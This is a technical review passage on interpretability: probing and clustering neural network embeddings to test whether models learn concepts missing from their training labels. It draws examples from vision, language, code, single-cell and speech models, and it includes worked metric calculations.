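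Probes could already identify features in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. In a second dataset, where small letters formed the outline of a large one, a probe on the same layer identified the large or the small letter more than 60 percent of the time, against 4.3 percent by chance. After training, probes identified the target feature more accurately, unless accuracy had already been perfect. Accuracy for the other features generally fell below that of the untrained network but stayed above chance. A researcher who compared the trained network only with chance would conclude that it had learned these features, even though training had weakened them.

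Training can make a feature harder to read from a network even if the feature predicts the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mostly kept colour, and in some layers shape became harder to read than before training. In general, the networks tended to keep whichever feature was easier to read from an untrained network. In the hygiene alarm, the sound of running water and the motion of scrubbing may both indicate washing. These results suggest that an encoder could keep whichever signal is easier to read before training and lose much of the other.

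A further experiment used strings of 32 binary numbers instead of images. The label agreed 90 percent of the time with a hard feature, which required an exclusive-or computation, and its agreement with an easy feature was varied. Even when the easy feature agreed with the label only 80 percent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover single input numbers with about 80 percent accuracy even when those numbers had no bearing on the label. An embedding can therefore retain the inputs needed to compute an unused concept without representing the concept itself, if combining those inputs takes further computation.

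A model can also learn an unlabeled distinction during training and then lose it. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, 2023) studied supervised contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give examples of the same class similar embeddings and examples of different classes dissimilar ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels of CIFAR-100 and used a linear probe to classify test images into the 100 original classes. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching about 80 percent for some classes, and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped.

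The probe's average accuracy ended at 26 percent. If the embedding identified only the group, the probe would have to guess among five classes and would be right at most 20 percent of the time, so little of the finer distinction was left. Xue and colleagues call this "class collapse." Its timing matters to anyone inspecting a trained monitor, because the alarm's accuracy would not reveal it.

Their theory shows that a low loss alone does not make an encoder lose the distinction between subclasses. In their model, an input is a sum of separate features plus noise. For example, the class might be dog or cat, and the subclass fluffy or not fluffy. The encoder is linear, f(x) = Wx + b. Many choices of W minimize the loss, and all of them give every training example of a class the same embedding. Some still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs in new examples, because there are too few training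 examples to fully determine W in a very high-dimensional space.

If the subclass feature averages zero over the data, the solution with the smallest weights has Wv₂ = 0, where v₂ is the feature's direction. No linear probe can then do better than guessing on the subclass. Xue and colleagues suspect that gradient descent favours such simple solutions, but they do not prove it.

These results conflict less with those of Yang and colleagues than they seem to. Both teams found that the original classes separate early in training. The 93 percent figure came from merging unrelated classes and training with an ordinary classification loss, while the 26 percent figure came from groups of related classes and a loss that explicitly draws each group together.

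### Sequence models

No equally clean test of label granularity is prominent in the work on sequence models. The nearest experiments change which information the task needs.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the encoders were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that read each sentence in both directions. The researchers built a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

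The probe scored 82.8 percent on the encoder that averaged its hidden states, and 82.9 percent when training used the same amount of data but included both tenses. Chance was 50 percent. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and the object.

Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors. These were pretrained GloVe vectors, which reflect how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. When the encoders started with random word vectors instead, it again made almost no difference whether the task could use tense. The tense probe scored 63.1 percent after training on past-tense sentences only and 63.8 percent after training on both tenses.

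When tense never varies in the training data, training does not push the encoder to ignore it, as it might when two activities share one label. A synthetic test by Ravichander and colleagues comes closer to the shared-label case. They trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell from the embedding whether a string contained a "c", well above chance, although the letter was noise for the task. An untrained LSTM might also carry some trace of the "c", because each letter has its own input vector. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant information can persist in a sequence model, but not that training taught the model to represent it.

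Board games provide a different test, because the rules determine the true state at every step. Researchers have trained transformers to predict moves in Othello from the preceding moves, without showing them the board. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so knowing the legal moves is not always enough to determine the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) takes a sequence model pretrained on a million games and trains it further to output the board position. In one example, the model's output was wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct position. The paper also finds that pretrained models tend to group sequences that lead to different positions but have the same legal next moves.

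The model still represents some of the finer state, however. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines the squares that have no effect on the current set of legal moves. The model represented these squares less well than the others, but probes could still recover their state better than chance. The paper attributes this to pre-caching and circuit sharing. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that will help with a later prediction, since a square that doesn't affect the current legal moves may affect the next ones. In circuit sharing, the same weights serve several positions in the sequence.

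For the alarm, this explanation applies to washing but not to eating. Washing may be irrelevant to the current window's label but determine the label a minute later, so retaining information about it can help the model predict later labels. Eating never affects the alarm. If the embeddings of eating and drinking remain distinct, the cause must be something else, such as a difference in how they sound.

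Changing the labels in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than changing them in training. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) tested seven language models on text with 28 emotion labels. Listing all the labels in the prompt affected the models' answers much more than the organisation of their hidden states. Broad emotional distinctions appeared with far fewer clusters than were needed for all 28 emotions, but there was finer structure too. This shows that coarse and fine categories can coexist in a sequence model, but not what training on the coarse ones alone would have produced.

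### Equal use, unequal variance

Even a concept that a model needs may have little influence on how its embeddings group. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of an input through separate outputs. They then measured how much of the embeddings' variance each feature explained. If φ(x) is the embedding of input x, with the average embedding subtracted, f(x) is the feature's value, and W is the best linear map from one to the other, this share is roughly

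R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²,

where E is the average over test inputs.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network got both right on every test example, but the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5 percent.

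The network still represented and used the hard feature. When the researchers shifted the embeddings along that feature's direction, they could change the network's answer for it without affecting the answer for the easy feature. But when they plotted the embeddings along the two directions with the most variance, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When they kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, and it recovered only when they kept at least four.

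Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning explains part of it. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, partly because a feature that rarely changes can't account for much variation. In the hygiene alarm, a proper wash fills eight of 120 windows, so washing could explain little of the variance in the embeddings even if every alarm depended on it.

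Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in transformers that read sequences. They trained 128 models to report eight features of a string of letters, one at a time in random order. Just before the output, simpler features explained more variance than complex ones, and features reported earlier explained more than those reported later.

In other sequence tasks, the feature that explained the most variance could change from layer to layer. For strings of nested brackets, it was the depth of nesting at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket just before the output. For English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because the model had more than two nouns to choose from.

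The bias sometimes favours harder features. In one task, image networks with shortcut connections favoured shape over colour, although they learned colour faster. The models in all these experiments were explicitly trained on the features, so the results concern how models organise concepts, not whether they learn concepts without labels.

### What helps an unneeded distinction survive

The width of an embedding affects how much information it retains about concepts missing from the labels. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained encoders with embeddings of 64 or 512 numbers on photographs of living things, labeled by either biological family or species. A probe then used the embedding and the true family to identify the species. Of the encoders trained on families, the wide ones retained more information about species than the narrow ones. Encoders trained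 on species retained the most. Ravichander and colleagues saw the same tendency when they varied their LSTM from 10 to 600 units. Smaller models did the main task equally well but kept less information about the irrelevant letter.

Extra dimensions are useful because they can hold differences that don't interfere with the label. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) trained a model to match photographs with the names of species and the broader groups they belong to. After extensive training, the model still represented variation within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes the absence of neural collapse partly to its use of text embeddings as targets, which, unlike ordinary yes-or-no labels, already reflect the biological hierarchy.

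The training objective can also preserve fine distinctions. Xue and colleagues added an unsupervised loss term that trains the encoder to give altered copies of one image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 classes rose from 26 to 41 percent. The equivalent for a sensor monitor would be to train it on both the alarm and a task such as recognising two altered copies of the same window.

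On this evidence, a model is most likely to keep a distinction it doesn't need if the distinction is easy to read from the raw input and the activities merged under one label are very different. A wide embedding also helps, as does distance from the output, since Hermann and Lampinen found that unneeded features were easier to read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer than from the layers after it. In some settings, long training makes the distinction less likely to survive, and a loss that pulls each class together makes it less likely still.

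Typing and clicking, or eating and drinking, could meet the favourable conditions in a wide encoder that reads one window at a time. It is hard to predict how much neural collapse would affect them, because the theory usually assumes classes of equal size and the alarm's labels are almost all zeros. If the activities stayed separate, that would not prove that the alarm taught the encoder to separate them. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, networks trained on different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

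As a direct test, a researcher could train the same encoder from scratch twice using Han and colleagues' rules, once on the meal rule, which treats eating and drinking alike, and once on the routine that requires both. Comparing the distance between eating and drinking in these two encoders and in an untrained copy would separate the effect of the labels from differences already present in the sound.

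## Clustering embeddings and comparing the clusters with human categories

To measure the distance between eating and drinking, a researcher has to choose those categories beforehand. With clustering, an algorithm first groups the embeddings without seeing any concept labels, and the researcher then compares the groups with human categories, as Elman did with his tree of words. If the groups match the categories, the embeddings are organised by those concepts.

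### From a layer to a set of clusters

The researcher first picks a layer and decides what each point should represent. Sequence models usually produce a vector at every step, but a category may apply to a longer span. Pooling combines several vectors into one, typically by averaging. For example, a language model that splits "housekeeping" into pieces gives each piece a vector, and the average of these can represent the word. Pooling too many vectors hides detail. Averaging all 120 windows of a hygiene recording would obscure the eight that show washing.

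K-means takes little compute, but it works best when clusters are round and of similar size. Hierarchical clustering, the method behind Elman's tree, can use Ward's criterion, which always merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of points, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on embeddings from a language model. A hierarchical method needed about 3.5 hours for 100,000 embeddings and 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000, while K-means handled 500,000 in about seven minutes with under 18 gigabytes.

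The clustering algorithm should run on the full embeddings, not on a two-dimensional projection, because projecting changes the distances. The researcher brings in the labels only after clustering. Trying many layers and reporting only the best match would use the labels to choose the layer, which would overstate how well the clusters match the labels.

### Scoring ten clips by hand

Suppose an encoder reduces each of ten clips to a single number. Five clips show washing and five show typing.

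| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | wash | wash | wash | wash | type | wash | type | type | type | type |
| Cluster | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |

K-means with two clusters splits the clips evenly, as in the bottom row. Each cluster has four clips of one activity and one of the other.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of clips. Let P be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and an activity, A the number that share a cluster, B the number that share an activity, and N the number of all pairs. Then

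ARI = (P − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

AB/N is the expected value of P if the clips were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average. Here each group of four contributes six pairs, so P = 12. Each cluster of five contains ten pairs, as does each activity, so A = B = 20, and N = 45. The chance term is 400/45 = 8.9, and the ARI is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28. This is far below 0.8, the fraction of clips in the "right" cluster.

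Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a clip's cluster reduces uncertainty about its activity. If p_ij is the share of clips in cluster i with activity j, and p_i and q_j are the shares of that cluster and that activity, then

I = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / (p_i q_j)).

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is usually I divided by the average of the two entropies, H(clusters) = −Σ p_i log p_i and H(activities) = −Σ q_j log q_j. With logarithms to base 2, both entropies are 1 bit here, and I = 0.8 log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.1/0.25) = 0.28. The NMI is therefore also 0.28, although I and NMI usually differ.

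The silhouette score uses distances. For one clip, let a be its average distance to the other clips in its group, and b its average distance to the clips in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1, and the score is the average over all clips. The result depends on what counts as a group. With the clusters as groups, the ten clips average 0.80. With the activities as groups, they average 0.38, because the two stray clips score badly. The washing clip at 11 has a = 8.5 and b = 3.2, so s = −0.62.

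The first figure doesn't depend on the activities, so it would still be 0.80 if the two clusters were recordings from two different kitchens. Some papers also rescale the silhouette to (s + 1)/2, which turns 0.38 into 0.69. On that scale 0.5 means that the groups overlap, so a score of 0.55 indicates very little separation.

### How the scores can mislead

The number of clusters matters a great deal. The table compares the result above with two other ways of dividing the same ten clips.

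| Clusters | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each with four clips of one activity and one of the other | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Four, with each activity split into a three and a two | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Ten, with one clip in each | 0 | 0.46 |

Putting each of the ten clips in its own cluster groups nothing, yet it gives a higher normalised mutual information than the two clusters k-means found. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) uses this extreme case to explain the bias. When every clip has its own cluster, the table that links clusters to activities is the list of correct labels, but ordinary mutual information leaves out the information needed to specify that table. The score before normalisation is therefore the highest possible. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* (Mahmoudi and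 Jemielniak, 2024) later formally proved that the bias grows with the number of clusters. A common correction, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the average score of random clusters of the same sizes, which reduces the score for the ten single-clip clusters to zero.

The four-cluster row has the opposite problem. No cluster mixes washing with typing, but the ARI is only 0.43. An encoder that separated the start of a wash from its end would lose points this way, although it might represent washing very well. *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* (Luo, Germain and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about cells, whose types form a hierarchy while the labels usually capture only one level.

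Rare concepts have little effect on ARI and NMI. For example, a recording might have 120 windows, with 56 of typing, 56 of walking and eight of washing. If the algorithm puts all the walking in one cluster and all the typing and washing in another, it has missed washing entirely, but both scores are still 0.87. Luo and colleagues also compute agreement separately for each class and each cluster, which would help here because only eight of the 64 windows in the mixed cluster show washing.

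The same embeddings can have different silhouettes under different distances. Euclidean distance depends on both the lengths and the directions of the vectors, while cosine distance depends only on their directions. If louder recordings have longer vectors, quiet washing might be (1, 0), loud washing (10, 0) and quiet typing (0, 1). Quiet washing is then nearer to quiet typing by Euclidean distance, but nearer to loud washing by cosine distance. Luo and colleagues found this problem in data on which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell. Many cells had low or negative silhouettes although their types were well separated, because cells with more recorded DNA fragments had longer vectors. Switching to cosine distance largely fixed this. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which looks for concepts in language models, scales every vector to the same length before clustering, which has much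 the same effect as using cosine distance. It also evaluates the clusters with a density-based score, which doesn't require them to be round.

Silhouette scores based on labels are especially hard to compare across embeddings. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) point out that the score was designed for choosing the number of clusters within one embedding. On bone marrow cells, the score was almost the same for an embedding with uncorrected differences between laboratories as for one with a mild correction. ARI and NMI ranked the embeddings in the expected order.

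A low score does not show that the model lacks a concept. The algorithm may have grouped the clips by background noise, or into finer categories than the labels. The concept may also account for too little of the variance to affect the clusters, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

### Word clusters in BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that learned mainly by filling in missing words, without any grammatical labels. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) kept about 210,000 word occurrences from 250,000 news sentences, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. When BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the embeddings of the pieces. They then clustered each layer's embeddings separately using Ward's method, stopping at 1,000 clusters. They chose that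 number by hand to avoid very large and very small clusters, after two standard methods, including the silhouette, gave unreliable results.

A cluster counted as matching a category if at least 90 percent of its words belonged to that category. In the last layer, 30 percent of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23 percent matched a pattern of capital letters. No other type of category matched more than 10 percent of the clusters. These figures overlap because a cluster of capitalised names can match more than one type of category.

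The 30 percent depends heavily on how fine the categories are. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share rose to 50 percent with the same clusters. A cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns fails the test if the two have separate tags but passes if they share one. The tags came from classifiers built on BERT, so the classifiers' mistakes may have followed BERT's own groupings.

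Three annotators then examined 279 clusters drawn at random from all 1,000, matched and unmatched. They judged 243 (87 percent) meaningful. Most of the names they gave the clusters concerned meaning, and many were narrower than any standard tag. BERT had separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, and land animals from sea animals. One cluster contained "housekeeper" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "aunt". Among the clusters that matched no predefined category, some combined several categories, such as different verb forms. Others made sense but had no tag, such as a cluster of compound words, and some made no sense.

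The 87 percent is harder to interpret than the 30 percent. A cluster passed if the annotators found any shared spelling, grammar or meaning in it, and people are good at finding something in common in a list of words. Dalvi and colleagues did not show the annotators clusters from an untrained network, so we don't know how many of those would have passed.

Comparing layers gives some idea of where the clusters come from. The initial word vectors, which BERT produces before using any context, clustered mostly by shared letter sequences. Clusters matched parts of speech most often in the middle and upper layers, which suggests that context contributed to those matches. Matches with WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, were more common at the start and fell after the middle layers. Clustering only the last layer would therefore underestimate how well BERT groups words by dictionary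 meaning.

Dalvi and colleagues also tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centre. This worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes, and a trained classifier did better. K-means forms its clusters by assigning points to the nearest centre, so it could have missed some of these groups.

### Code models and the effect of new labels

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to three models trained on computer code. It used k-means with 350 clusters per layer and compared the clusters with syntax categories that a parser assigned to each token. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a category at the 90 percent threshold.

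That is 94 percent, but the clusters covered only 36 of the 72 categories. The two figures can differ so much because the matching rule only requires a cluster to be pure. Several clusters can match the same common category, and a rare category may have no cluster of its own. A cluster with a single token would pass automatically. The categories, the algorithm and the number of clusters all differ between the code and English results, so the gap between 94 percent for code and 30 percent for English doesn't measure how much better code models learn syntax.

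In all three models, syntactic matches were most common in the early and middle layers and then levelled off or declined, unlike matches with parts of speech in BERT. Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the clusters survived edits that preserved the code's meaning. They measured the overlap between old and new clusters as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either cluster. Renaming variables left an average overlap of about two thirds. Reordering statements disrupted the clusters more, with an overlap as low as 53 percent.

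Their most relevant result for high-level labels comes from further training. They trained CodeBERT on several tasks and clustered its last layer again:

| Training | Clusters matching a category, of 350 | Categories found, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeBERT | 328 | 36 |
| Then a syntax label for each token | 341 | 55 |
| Then one label per program: compile error or not | 306 | 25 |

Fewer syntax categories had clusters of their own after CodeBERT was trained on the high-level label for compile errors, even though whether a program compiles depends partly on its syntax. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more abstract groupings. The model may still have contained the missing distinctions in a form that k-means did not pick up. CodeBERT had already learned from large amounts of code before this training, so the experiment can't show which groups would form in a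 network trained only on the compile-error label.

### Cell types and simple baselines

A cluster may match a human category because the category was already easy to find in the input. Biologists encountered this problem with Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained to predict hidden values in the gene-activity records of tens of millions of human cells. Geneformer reads each record as a list of genes ordered by activity, and averages its gene vectors to get one embedding per cell. Neither model needed cell-type labels for this training, but biologists hoped that cells of the same type would cluster together.

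Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested this on five datasets without training the two models further. They averaged ARI, NMI and a rescaled silhouette score that treats cell types as the groups. For ARI and NMI, they clustered each embedding at 20 levels of detail and kept the clustering with the highest NMI. Using the labels to choose the clusters somewhat inflates the scores, but they applied the same procedure to every method.

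The simplest baseline used no neural network and kept only the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most. Overall, it scored higher than both Geneformer and scGPT. Two established methods, scVI and Harmony, also did better on most datasets, but unlike this baseline, they had the advantage of being fitted to each dataset and given information about which experiment each cell came from. scGPT beat all the baselines on only one dataset, of about 12,000 blood cells.

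The pretrained versions of scGPT had a higher median score than a copy with random weights, and the improvement was clear on the blood cells. But a version trained only on kidney cells failed to beat the random copy on some datasets. Even when training improved the grouping by cell type, the grouping could still be worse than in the raw gene measurements.

A plot coloured by cell type could not have revealed this. It shows whether the cell types form separate groups, but not whether the raw genes would have separated them as well or better, which requires the same measurement on both. scGPT's embeddings of pancreas cells did show some separation by cell type, but colouring the same plot by experiment showed that the main groups followed the laboratory technique instead. The plots also did not always agree with the scores, which were computed from the full embeddings. *Zero-shot evaluation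 reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology* says the weakness had gone unnoticed mainly because earlier work usually showed the models after further training on a specific task. If that task is naming cell types, the training would be expected to separate them in the plot.

Later work has broadly confirmed the result for clustering. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 13 datasets. The baseline took the 2,000 most variable genes and compressed them to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. It ranked second overall. The only model to rank higher, SCimilarity, isn't a transformer. On stomach cells of 20 types, SCimilarity had an ARI of 0.68 and the baseline 0.65, while the next best models reached about 0.57.

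Models that cluster cell types poorly can still be good at other things. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* places scGPT and Geneformer among its top three of eleven models, but it covers eight tasks, includes further training and scores ease of use. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, a larger Geneformer without further training outperformed fully trained alternatives on four tasks about genes, such as picking out those that a particular protein regulates. Clustering cells does not test performance on these tasks.

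When Hou and colleagues clustered data on where gene activity occurs in tissue samples, none of the models beat the baseline. For similar data from kidney and lung tumours, they gave each method five labelled examples of every type of region, such as tumour or normal tissue, and assigned each remaining point to the type with the nearest average embedding. Most of the models beat the raw gene measurements on this task. The samples differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that the embeddings contained distinctions between regions that clustering alone could easily miss.

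## Probing with labelled sequences

Probing uses concept labels from the start, whereas clustering uses them only at the end. A researcher runs a trained model on sequences with known concepts and trains a probe to predict those concepts from the embeddings. The model's weights stay fixed, so when a probe for washing is trained on the hygiene monitor's embeddings, only the probe learns from the washing labels.

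### Setting up the test

To probe the monitor, a researcher would record people washing, typing, eating and so on, and label each 2.5-second window with its activity. They would then freeze the monitor, run the recordings through it and save each window's embedding at a chosen layer. They would train the probe on some of these embeddings and test it on the rest, using a separate probe for each layer. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) follows this procedure with speech recognisers. It also restricts the probe to one time step, so any information about the surrounding sounds has to come from the model.

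How the researcher splits the data can decide the result. Neighbouring windows of one wash are nearly identical, so if a random split put them on both sides, the probe could score well by recognising a particular tap. Putting all of a person's recordings on one side prevents this. Researchers similarly hold out speakers when they work with speech, and hold out templates when they build sentences from them, because a probe might otherwise learn a template's fixed words instead of the concept. To choose the best layer, the researcher needs a third set of recordings, separate from the test set. The researcher also needs to know how common each activity is, because if half of the test windows show walking, a probe that always predicts "walking" scores 50 percent.

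### A clip alone and a clip in a sequence

The researcher can feed the monitor a washing clip by itself or as part of a five-minute recording. An encoder that processes one window at a time produces the same embeddings for the clip either way, but the later layers combine windows, so their outputs for the clip may differ.

The later layers of an error-free hygiene monitor need to distinguish washing from typing only after a toilet visit. A researcher who probed those layers only with isolated clips might wrongly conclude that they contain no information about washing.

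In long recordings, people often wash soon after a flush, so a probe could predict washing from traces of the flush in the hidden state. Splicing clips together in random order removes that clue. But it also creates abrupt joins that were absent from the training data, so it makes sense to test the probe on natural recordings as well.

### Running totals in arithmetic networks

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to find out how a network reaches its answer. They trained recurrent networks on bracketed sums of whole numbers from −10 to 10, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The networks read one symbol at a time, and the only training label was the value of the whole expression, here −1.

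There are at least two ways to work this out from left to right. A recursive strategy solves the innermost bracket first and stores earlier results until it needs them. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number immediately, which requires keeping track of the signs in front of open brackets. The two give different intermediate results:

| Symbol just read | Recursive result | Cumulative result |
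|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent (Elman) networks and 20 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, whose learned gates control how much of the old hidden state to keep. Each network had a hidden layer of only 15 units. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and most of the GRUs also handled lengths they had not been trained on.

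The researchers first plotted the activity of single units in the best GRU. Two units changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had hardly any weight in the output. The researchers found it hard to draw firm conclusions from such plots, so they trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the intermediate results of each strategy at every step.

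On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative results and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted. It was right at least 98 percent of the time for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 percent for those with nine.

The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden state, so if the network is accurate, a linear probe can read the final total from that state. Probing for the earlier totals provides new information because they had no labels. Comparing two strategies on the same hidden states is also more informative than a single high score. However, the recursive result resets at every opening bracket, which may make it harder to read from any network's state, trained or not. Running the same probes on an untrained GRU would test this.

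The probes for the cumulative strategy also did badly on expressions whose brackets cluster at the end, such as (1 + (2 + 3)), though they did well when the brackets cluster at the start, as in ((1 + 2) + 3). A program that followed the strategy exactly would not produce this difference, because expressions with brackets at the end don't require it to recall an earlier sign after a bracket closes. The GRU's method was therefore close to the cumulative strategy but not identical to it.

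In the hygiene monitor, the equivalent of a running total is the number of time windows with washing since the last flush. A probe for that number would test whether the model has the memory that the rule requires, which a probe for washing alone would not.

### Speech sounds in a recogniser trained on transcripts

Speech recognition comes closer to the monitor's situation because the input is real sound. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, probed DeepSpeech2, a network trained on 1,000 hours of read English with transcripts. A transcript gives the letters in order but not their timing, and letters do not always correspond to sounds, as with the silent "g" in "bought". The training loss sums the probabilities of all possible alignments between the letters and the audio, so the network never receives a label for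 a particular sound.

Belinkov and Glass then ran the frozen network on TIMIT, a set of recordings in which annotators had marked where each of 60 speech sounds begins and ends. TIMIT's test speakers don't appear in its training set. The probe had one hidden layer of 500 units and predicted the sound at each time step.

The network had two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent ones. Accuracy at identifying sounds from these layers rose at the first convolutional layer, fell sharply at the second, climbed again to 33.67 percent at the fifth recurrent layer, and then declined. Always guessing the most common sound would have been right 7.25 percent of the time. A smaller version of the network made more mistakes in its transcripts but reached 37.77 percent at its third recurrent layer, so better transcription didn't make the sounds easier to identify from the network's layers.

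Comparing the network's layers with its raw input matters more for the question of learning. Belinkov and Glass also probed that input, a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each moment. For broad classes such as vowels and nasals, the spectrogram and the first convolutional layer gave the best results. For most classes, the fifth recurrent layer did worse than the spectrogram at identifying the class and at telling apart the sounds within it. The clearest exception was affricates such as "ch", which begin like a "t" and end like a "sh".

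So the network contained information about the sounds, but training on transcripts mostly hadn't made them easier for a probe to identify than they were in the input. Even the gain for affricates might not depend on training, because a recurrent layer combines several time steps, while the probe on the spectrogram was given only one. When Belinkov and Glass gave their probes a window of several time steps, accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

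### Trends, seasons and level shifts

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) applied the same method to Chronos and MOMENT, two networks pretrained on large collections of measurements to forecast values or fill in missing ones. They fed the models artificial series generated from known formulas. A trend was x_t = βt + noise, a level shift was x_t = noise before time τ and Δ + noise from then on, and seasonal patterns were sums of sine waves. They then used linear probes to try to recover parameters such as β, Δ and the frequency from the average embedding at each layer.

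Slopes and level shifts were among the easiest concepts to recover, and frequencies were among the hardest. Most concepts became readable by the second layer, and changes in variance became clearer in deeper layers.

Some of this ordering could come from the input. The usual estimate of a slope is a weighted sum of the values in the series, so a linear probe could get much of it from the raw data. However, no weighted sum gives the frequency of a wave that can start at any point in its cycle. The probes also did well on how strongly each value depends on the one before it. This result is better evidence that the models process the input, because estimating that dependence requires multiplying neighbouring values. But Pandey and colleagues report no results for untrained copies of the models, which might compute something similar.

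The paper also tested probes trained on single patterns using series that combined two patterns. This is similar to the comparison between isolated clips and clips in a longer sequence. The probes did worse on the combined series, which the paper interprets as interference between concepts.

Probes may have failed on some of the combinations for another reason. In one design, the middle part of a series came from a second pattern, moved up or down to join smoothly with what came before. If the second pattern was a level shift that happened before the middle part began, this adjustment removed the information about the shift's size, so no probe could have recovered it. Where the information survives in the series, training new probes on the combined series would show whether the model had lost it or only encoded it differently.

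Another test gave a more favourable result. In most layers, the sum of the embeddings of two patterns pointed in almost the same direction as the embedding of their combination (cosine similarity near 1). This would also happen if all of a layer's embeddings shared a large component, so the result needs a comparison with mismatched patterns.

A sequence probe can also show where in a series a pattern becomes readable. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) measured how well patterns separate at each layer and at each patch, a short block of consecutive values.

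### Could the probe have done the work?

Probes are also trained on labels. If an embedding preserves all the information in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any concept from it, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the model learned without them.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it every time the word occurred, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

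| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

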